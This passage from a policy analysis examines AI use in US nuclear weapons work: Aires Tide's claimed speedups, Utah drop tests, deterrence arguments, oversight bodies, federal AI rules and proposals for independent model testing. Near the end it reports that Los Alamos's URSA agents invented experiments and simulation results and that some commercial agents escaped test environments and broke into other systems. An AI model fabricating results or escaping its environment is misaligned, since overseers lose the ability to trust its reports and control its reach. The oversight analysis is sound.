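NNSA compares Aires Tide only with "traditional manufacturing" and gives no costs or dates for the older method. Sandia provides the only public baseline. The laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, a process that would normally take about two years. That gives a factor of

$$\frac{24 \text{ months}}{5 \text{ months}} = 4.8$$

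If the project instead ended with the drop test on 19 May, it took about seven months, and the speedup falls to a factor of about 3.4. Five months would be seven times faster only if the usual time were almost three years.

NNSA may have been referring to manufacturing alone. Sandia printed the full-size body in less than six days, so a factor of seven would imply a usual time of about six weeks. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, also spoke of "producing these vehicles in weeks" when she gave the cost factor of 15. If so, both figures could be correct, but they would not show how much faster or cheaper the whole development was. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team has data for comparing costs and times. Publishing these data would settle the matter, especially if they showed whether the costs include staff, failed prototypes and time on the supercomputers.

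Some of the saving came from 3D printing. Sandia designed the cone as seven pieces that fit inside one another, printed them all at once and then assembled them, which it says greatly reduced time and cost compared with printing them one by one. Engineers could have printed a hand-designed cone the same way. Outside the laboratories, Saab and Divergent have also printed a large structure, an aircraft fuselage, according to Aerospace Testing International. The AI saved time mainly in design, because engineers no longer had to set up each simulation themselves.

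No one can tell from the public figures how much of the credit belongs to AI and how much to printing, but an invented example shows how the two might combine. Suppose a vehicle usually takes 12 months to design and another 12 to build and test, and that AI cuts the design time to three months and printing cuts the rest to two.

| Method | Total time (months) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 1 |
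| AI only | 15 | 1.6 |
| Printing only | 14 | 1.7 |
| Both | 5 | 4.8 |

The two technologies together speed up the work by a factor of 4.8. Either one alone achieves less than a factor of two, because the other half of the work remains slow.

A third possible reason for the saving is that Sandia built Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, "not for production". Its engineers may have skipped checks and paperwork that a production vehicle would need. If they did, and the two-year baseline includes those steps, part of the saving came from skipping them rather than from AI or printing. To measure the effect of AI, NNSA could ask two teams with printers to design the same vehicle and let only one use AI.

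Work on the vehicle began in October 2025, before President Trump signed the Genesis order on 24 November, so NNSA's claim that Genesis produced it also needs qualification. The project mostly shows what the laboratories could do with Venado, El Capitan and the OpenAI model, which were already in place. Genesis may have helped later with coordination, and Turner said one of the main challenges was getting the sites to communicate and share design files.

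### The drops in Utah

NNSA reports two successful flight tests in May 2026 at Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. A hydrogen balloon carried each vehicle to about 32,000 feet (9.8 kilometres) and released it. The vehicles had flight controls to keep them stable, and their sensors measured shock and vibration. Both were smaller than the cone on the National Mall, and Sandia describes the one it dropped on 19 May as half-size. The team recovered one vehicle for further study. None of these accounts mentions a flight by the full-size cone.

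A fall from that height is much gentler than re-entry from space. Even without air resistance, a vehicle released at rest would reach a speed of only

$$v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 9{,}750} \approx 437 \text{ metres per second}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height in metres. The warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres per second. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the warhead has more than 250 times as much energy as a kilogram of the dropped vehicle, and much of it turns into heat in the surrounding air. The drops could test the vehicle's stability, its sensors and the strength of its printed body, but not whether it would survive re-entry or whether the simulations of that heat were right. Size also matters, because a half-size copy made of the same material vibrates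 at about twice the frequency of the original.

Tests on real missiles come closer to the conditions a weapon would face. For a Minuteman III test, the Air Force fits a missile from its operational fleet with an unarmed re-entry vehicle full of instruments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests*. Each test uses up a missile. Cheap vehicles would let engineers test new parts more often and save the missiles for final checks. Los Alamos has pursued the same goal with a commercial partner's rocket, which carried a vehicle with a new kind of heat shield in November 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos conducts rocket launch to test new concepts* (2026).

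Data from a flight test vehicle can show what a warhead's parts have to withstand and whether a particular part still works afterwards, but not whether the warhead would explode as intended, how its plutonium has aged or whether it would be safe in an accident. Designing a test vehicle quickly also does not prove that AI could help design a warhead as quickly. The Aires Tide team could check its simulations in a wind tunnel and then in flight, all within months, but warhead designers have no such final check.

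### Speed as a deterrent

Williams nevertheless sees Aires Tide as a model for weapons. He wants NNSA to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those it already plans, quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions. In his view, the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China rather than an arms race. He argues that if it can field a tailored weapon quickly, rivals have less reason to seek an advantage from new kinds of nuclear weapon.

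A simple model captures the logic. Suppose that a new weapon gives a rival an advantage worth $b$ per year until the United States responds after $T$ years, and costs $C$ to develop. The rival gains from developing it only if

$$bT > C$$

Cutting the response time from ten years to two reduces the benefit by four-fifths, so fewer new weapons are worth developing.

The model does not consider that the United States might use its speed to move first. Russia and China cannot be sure that the United States would only respond, particularly when Williams openly proposes weapons beyond current plans. Their best protection may be to speed up their own design work. All three countries could then develop new weapons faster, with none gaining a lasting lead. Inspectors could do little to limit such a race, because they can count missiles but cannot measure how fast a laboratory designs weapons.

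In *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, Major Daniel McGinnis-Welsh of the US Air Force argues more generally against pursuing new technology without a coherent strategy. He calls this American habit "bootstrapping" and warns that it could restart an unsustainable arms race. He also considers limited nuclear war impractical, which casts doubt on the value of weapons tailored for limited use. He favours a balanced force of advanced nuclear systems and does not oppose modernisation. The article does not discuss Aires Tide.

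Williams's argument would be stronger if NNSA could also manufacture and certify new warheads quickly, but even modest changes take it a decade. Aires Tide has no nuclear parts, so it is no evidence that NNSA could make them faster. Very new designs might also increase pressure to resume nuclear testing. Rivals may react to the promise of rapid new weapons well before the United States can produce them. Williams compared the project to the Manhattan Project, according to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026). That comparison also supports his critics, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the first American test.

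Williams also promises that humans will stay in charge. He separates designing weapons from deciding to use them, and says that AI can support human experts but never replace their judgement and accountability. Engineers did choose between the AI's options for Aires Tide, but an engineer who receives five good options does not know what the agent discarded. URSA's invented results show that someone also has to check that the agent ran the simulations. Williams does not say how much of the time NNSA saves with AI would go to these checks.

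## Who checks the laboratories' use of AI

Most of the people who oversee the laboratories' AI already oversaw other things, such as warheads, contracts or hazardous buildings. NNSA's 2023 strategy also limits AI in high-consequence decisions to validated or supervised uses. But staff of the laboratories and NNSA wrote that strategy, and someone outside the project has to notice if a team ignores it.

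### What each body can see

| Who checks | What they examine | What they can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another weapons laboratory | Designs, simulations and test data | Challenge the results | Errors that both laboratories share |
| Laboratory directors, in the yearly assessment | The condition of each warhead type | Report doubts to the president | Tools used several steps before the conclusion |
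| NNSA's field offices | The contractor's daily work | Mark down its performance, which affects its fee | Technical faults, for lack of specialists |
| The department's inspector general | Fraud, waste, security and management | Investigate and recommend | Whether the physics is right |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Safety at nuclear facilities | Make recommendations that the energy secretary must answer | Whether a weapon design works |
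| GAO | Mostly what Congress asks about | Audit and recommend | Subjects nobody has asked about |
| Congress | Budgets, laws and classified briefings | Change the law or withhold money | Problems that nobody reports to it |

The reviewers in the first two checks are the best informed. Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, so each has experts who can challenge the other's work. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess the warheads and state whether any problem requires a nuclear test. By law they use "red teams" of experts to look for weaknesses in the assessment before it goes through the secretaries of energy and defence to the president. These reviewers have the clearances, data and knowledge of physics to recognise a bad surrogate model. But to catch one, they need to know that a network produced a particular number, or have their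 own calculation that disagrees with it.

Peer review also works best when the two laboratories use different methods, because they are then less likely to miss the same errors. If each laboratory's reviewers catch 70 per cent of serious errors and the two teams work independently, 9 per cent of errors get past both. If both teams check their work with the same language model, and the second therefore misses 80 per cent of the errors that the first missed, 24 per cent get past both. The weapons laboratories already share El Capitan and the OpenAI model on Venado. Common software under the Genesis Mission would weaken peer review further unless each laboratory kept some tools of its own.

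NNSA's field offices are closest to the daily work. Their federal staff can see classified projects, but there are now fewer federal staff. The Department of Energy lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). GAO reported in October 2026 that NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, adds that NNSA has lost more staff than it gained in its recent hiring. If the agency has had to cut back its oversight of nuclear material, a duty it has had from the start, it probably has few people to spare for examining neural networks.

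In August 2026 the department also revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and production sites and cancelled four others, moving from checking procedure towards judging contractors by their results. Critics in Congress fear that this weakens safety reporting. Judging by results suits AI projects that produce them quickly, such as recovering metal from old magnets. In weapons simulation the decisive result may never come, so overseers can judge little except the procedure, including how carefully the team validated its model.

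The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, advises on hazards to workers and the public, so it could comment on a safety plan for a plutonium building that AI had helped to write. It cannot order a facility to close. The inspector general and GAO can examine almost anything, including classified work, but they mostly employ auditors and investigators and choose a few subjects each year.

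### Rules for agencies, and who escapes them

The White House Office of Management and Budget issues the main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health or safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

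Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment, and a named official has to accept the risk in writing. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and make sure people can intervene. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. There are exceptions for small pilot projects, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical work. Most agencies also have to publish a list of their AI uses every year.

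Much of the laboratories' work falls outside these rules. The legal definition of an agency excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defence research. The memorandum does cover AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so lawyers could dispute which laboratory work it covers. The memorandum does not cover AI that scientists use for basic or applied research, unless the aim is to build an AI application for an agency, so it probably does not apply to Livermore's ignition forecast.

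The most important exemption for weapons work covers national security systems, which are computer systems that serve intelligence or military purposes, or that classification procedures protect at all times, whether an agency or its contractor runs them. Los Alamos's Venado has met that definition since it moved to the classified network. A companion memorandum on buying AI has the same exemption and also excludes AI that a contractor uses only incidentally, according to Thomson Reuters (2025).

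The Biden administration's versions of both memoranda also exempted national security systems. But in October 2024, President Biden signed a separate national security memorandum on AI, with a framework of rules for the exempt systems. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI, assess the risks and test systems before relying on them.

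It is uncertain whether the framework still has any force. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the national security memorandum was a separate document. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum replaced only the rules for systems outside national security. In a note on national security systems, the office refers agencies to "existing guidelines" and gives three older Pentagon or intelligence agency policies as examples, but does not mention the 2024 framework. The omission does not cancel the framework, but it suggests that the office did not expect agencies to rely on it. None of the three policies was written for NNSA, so a laboratory looking for rules on a classified surrogate model would find little in them.

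Congress has focused mainly on launch decisions. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes this as a statement of policy and argues that keeping a human involved leaves other problems unsolved. Section 1638 sets no tests or penalties, and it does not apply to a network that simulates an ageing warhead or a chatbot that summarises old test reports. The proposed ATOMIC Act would not fill this gap, because it deals with the nuclear risks of companies' models rather than the laboratories' own use of AI.

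### One tool in two versions

These rules divide the laboratories' work. For example, a hypothetical program that looks for cracks in X-ray images of metal parts could have two versions. The unclassified version would inspect tanks of compressed gas, which can kill people if they burst. The classified version, trained on secret images, would inspect warhead parts.

The budget office presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to test equipment whose failure would be a serious safety risk. So if NNSA's own staff use an AI program to decide whether a tank is safe, they have to test the program first, get an independent review and include it in the public list. It is open to dispute whether these rules apply when the contractor's engineers use the program to make that decision. The rules do not apply when a scientist uses it to study how cracks grow.

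| Rule or check | Gas tanks (unclassified) | Warhead parts (classified) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office's rules for high-impact AI | Yes, if NNSA relies on it; disputable if only the contractor does | No |
| Public list of AI uses | Same as above | No |
| 2024 national security framework | No | Written for such systems, but of uncertain force |
| NNSA's cybersecurity directive | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted Data rules | No | Yes, if the images reveal weapons design |
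| Weapons peer review and yearly assessment | No | Yes, but of the warhead rather than the program |
| Section 1638 on presidential decisions | No | No |
| Audits by GAO or the inspector general | Possible, and usually public | Possible, but often secret |

Some rules would still apply to the classified version. Weapons engineers have long-standing procedures for accepting a part, and they would probably compare the program with human inspectors before trusting it. But the organisation that wants to use the program sets those procedures, and no rule clearly in force requires an independent reviewer to examine the AI itself. The public would also have no way of knowing the program existed.

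### What auditors have found

Auditors have looked closely at the security of the computers that run such programs. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) measured NNSA and its contractors against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring systems continuously. For traditional IT, which includes the computers that weapons designers use, NNSA had fully adopted four of the six and its contractors three. For the software that runs manufacturing equipment and building controls, NNSA had fully adopted none. Three of the seven site contractors did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

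GAO made nine recommendations, and NNSA agreed with them all. GAO reported in June 2023 that NNSA had not fully carried out any of them as of May. NNSA has since completed all nine. In September 2023 it produced a strategy for protecting the IT inside weapons and in the equipment that connects to them. In September 2024 it issued a revised cybersecurity directive, which requires contractors to monitor their subcontractors and makes that monitoring part of the contractors' yearly evaluation.

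These are real improvements, but GAO closed the recommendations mostly based on new directives, plans and strategies. These documents show that NNSA now requires the right things, but testing whether each site does them would provide stronger evidence. None of the nine recommendations concerns AI, and NNSA finished the work eight months before OpenAI's o3 arrived at Los Alamos. GAO asked NNSA to review the directive at least every three years, and commercial AI models go through several generations in that time.

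Security will also matter more inside the weapons. NNSA officials told GAO that current weapons generally contain little vulnerable IT because they are old, but that weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. If agents help to write or test the software in those weapons, somebody will also have to check the agents' work.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) examines AI directly, but in a different part of the department, the office that handles intelligence and counterintelligence. That office had met only one of 13 requirements in a 2022 law on AI. Eleven of the others depended on the Director of National Intelligence, who had not yet issued the necessary policies. The audit excluded AI that the laboratories develop with money from other intelligence agencies. The auditors list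 the office's work with NNSA to allow Restricted Data on approved computers that host AI models as a positive step. Auditors of weapons work would want to examine that arrangement, but this audit was about compliance with the 2022 law.

More recent work has been on other subjects. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists the audits and inspections that the office published between October 2025 and March 2026, and none has AI in its title. Nine deal with what contractors charged the government. In one of these, auditors questioned $63.6 million at Livermore that the contractor had earned but entered in the wrong category. The accountants who do this kind of audit are not equipped to test a neural network.

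The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General considers AI a challenge for the department. In a December 2025 review, it advised the department to set up a comprehensive framework for governing AI, and a department official said a strategy and compliance plan were in preparation. The same review describes confusion over who is in charge of cybersecurity. Some sites took direction from the local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer. Others resisted department-wide measures as "unfunded mandates". New rules on AI would have to pass through the same chain of command.

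Anyone checking the laboratories' use of AI would also have to start from an incomplete list of computers. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), published by the department's Office of Inspector General, reports that an audit by the accounting firm KPMG found the department had not finished a comprehensive inventory of its information systems. Without one, officials cannot be sure which systems run AI. The inspector general published only a summary because the full audit contains sensitive but unclassified information, and the public would see even less of an audit of AI on classified computers.

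NNSA does not yet know how many experts it will need. In July 2026 GAO reported that the agency had ranked 46 investments in scientific facilities for the next 20 years without fully working out what staff and equipment they would require. The audit was not about AI, which GAO treats as one of NNSA's computing methods and as a technology that may change the agency's priorities. But the missing analysis would help show whether the laboratories can recruit enough people who understand both weapons physics and machine learning. NNSA has promised to complete the analysis by the end of 2027 and to set up regular updates of the facilities plan by the end of 2026.

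Neither GAO nor the inspector general appears to have published an audit of AI in nuclear weapons work, though either may have done one in secret. GAO's work on the Pentagon suggests that part of such an audit could be public. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reviewed how the Pentagon puts its principles for responsible AI into practice. It reported that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI and that the office in charge faced workforce problems. That review began with a provision in a Senate report on the annual defence bill, as did GAO's 2022 and July 2026 reviews of NNSA. Congress could request a review of AI in nuclear weapons work in the same way.

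### When the model is a secret

In the United States, information about nuclear weapons design is legally secret from the moment somebody creates it. Officials can mark the sensitive paragraphs of a secret document and release the rest, but they cannot do this with a model because its weights mix together everything it learned. Someone who obtained a surrogate trained on secret simulations could enter a design and read off the result without seeing the simulation code, so the surrogate would need much the same protection as the code. A language model trained on secret reports might repeat passages from them.

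How much a model reveals depends on how its developers trained it. The Office of Management and Budget warns agencies that a model can expose details of its training data, but also tells them not to assume that it carries the same risks as the data. A small network that predicts one average quantity may reveal very little. But it is hard to prove that a large model has not memorised something, so the safe choice for a classification officer is to treat the whole model as secret. This prevents researchers outside the government from experimenting with the model, which is how they have found many of the known faults in public AI models.

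Publishing test results raises the same problem as marking Claude's answers. If a laboratory announced that its model had predicted a value of 104 for a weapon part, and that this was 4 per cent too high, anyone could work out that the true value is 100. Nobody could do this with an average error over several hundred undisclosed cases. NNSA could publish such averages, along with the number of cases and how the testers chose them. Officials might still object that rivals could learn from the averages how good American simulations are. But NNSA already advertises its speed and its supercomputers as a deterrent, and evidence of accuracy would serve the same purpose.

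The laboratories also have good reasons for this secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal treats warhead modelling as less risky than AI in early warning, but adds that a badly protected model could leak technical data about weapons. Each extra copy a laboratory makes for outside testers gives spies another chance to steal the model.

### Testing it anyway

The most direct remedy is to give outside scientists with security clearances access to the model so they can test it. JASON, a group of independent scientists who hold such clearances, has advised the government for decades. In 2006 it reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long plutonium pits last and issued an unclassified summary. A similar group could choose its own test cases for a secret surrogate, mostly designs near the edge of the training data, and compare the results with those of the full simulation code.

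Such a test need not be very large. If a model fails in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that 300 randomly chosen cases include at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

At an hour per case, this would take one reviewer about two months. It would not show whether the simulation code itself is right, and a random sample could miss a fault that appears only in rare designs.

Finding the reviewers may be harder than doing the tests. They need clearances, which can take a long time to obtain, and must understand both AI and weapons. Many people who qualify work for the laboratories or the companies that supply the models. NNSA would have to recruit some reviewers from universities and pay for their time. It would also have to let the reviewers publish a summary from which the laboratories could remove secrets but not criticism.

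Unclassified stand-in problems would let many more people take part in the checking. A laboratory could release a problem with similar mathematics, such as an imploding fusion capsule, together with the software it uses on secret work. Tests like this can reveal serious faults. On unclassified tasks, Los Alamos researchers found that their URSA agents invented experiments and simulation results, which would matter just as much in weapons work. Good results are less informative, because a model may do well on a fusion capsule and badly on a warhead. The version of the model on the classified computer may also differ, as with the language model for Aires Tide, whose guardrails the laboratories had specially configured. Outsiders would need to test the same configuration, or at least know what had changed.

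Rival teams already exist at Los Alamos and Livermore, and both have the necessary clearances. One laboratory could write difficult problems for the other's model and withhold the answers until the test was over. Because the two compete for work and prestige, each has a reason to look hard for faults in the other's model. However, both also want Congress to keep paying for AI, so neither has much to gain from showing that a method they share is unreliable. Rival teams are therefore better at finding faults in a particular model than at judging whether the laboratories should use that kind of model at all. An outside group like JASON is better suited to that question.

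The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common framework for assessing AI in both warhead work and the command of nuclear forces. Testers would measure how often a model's answers contain invented facts, and attack the system to see what it leaks. They would also watch people use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, which is especially useful because a tired physicist may accept an answer they would otherwise question. NNSA would help write the framework, but the Pentagon's AI office and the command in charge of nuclear forces would lead in applying it. That arrangement makes sense for early warning but suits warhead simulation less well, because neither organisation designs warheads and GAO has found that the AI office is already struggling to staff its work on responsible AI.

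Agents need checks on their behaviour as well as their answers. The department is already deploying them across its laboratories and wants to build a broader network, according to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026). In 2026 several commercial agents escaped their developers' test environments and broke into other computer systems. The laboratories should therefore use controls that an agent cannot change to limit what it can reach, even on an air-gapped network.

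Without waiting for a new framework, NNSA could take the simpler step of applying the budget office's rules for high-impact AI to its classified computers and keeping the results classified. National security systems are now exempt from the duty to test AI as well as the duty to publish its uses, although only publishing could reveal secrets. Under the rules, each laboratory would have a list of its AI systems and, for each system, a test record, a named reviewer who did not help build it, and an official with the power to switch it off. GAO's auditors with clearances could check all of these without judging the physics, and tell the public how many systems lacked a test or a reviewer.
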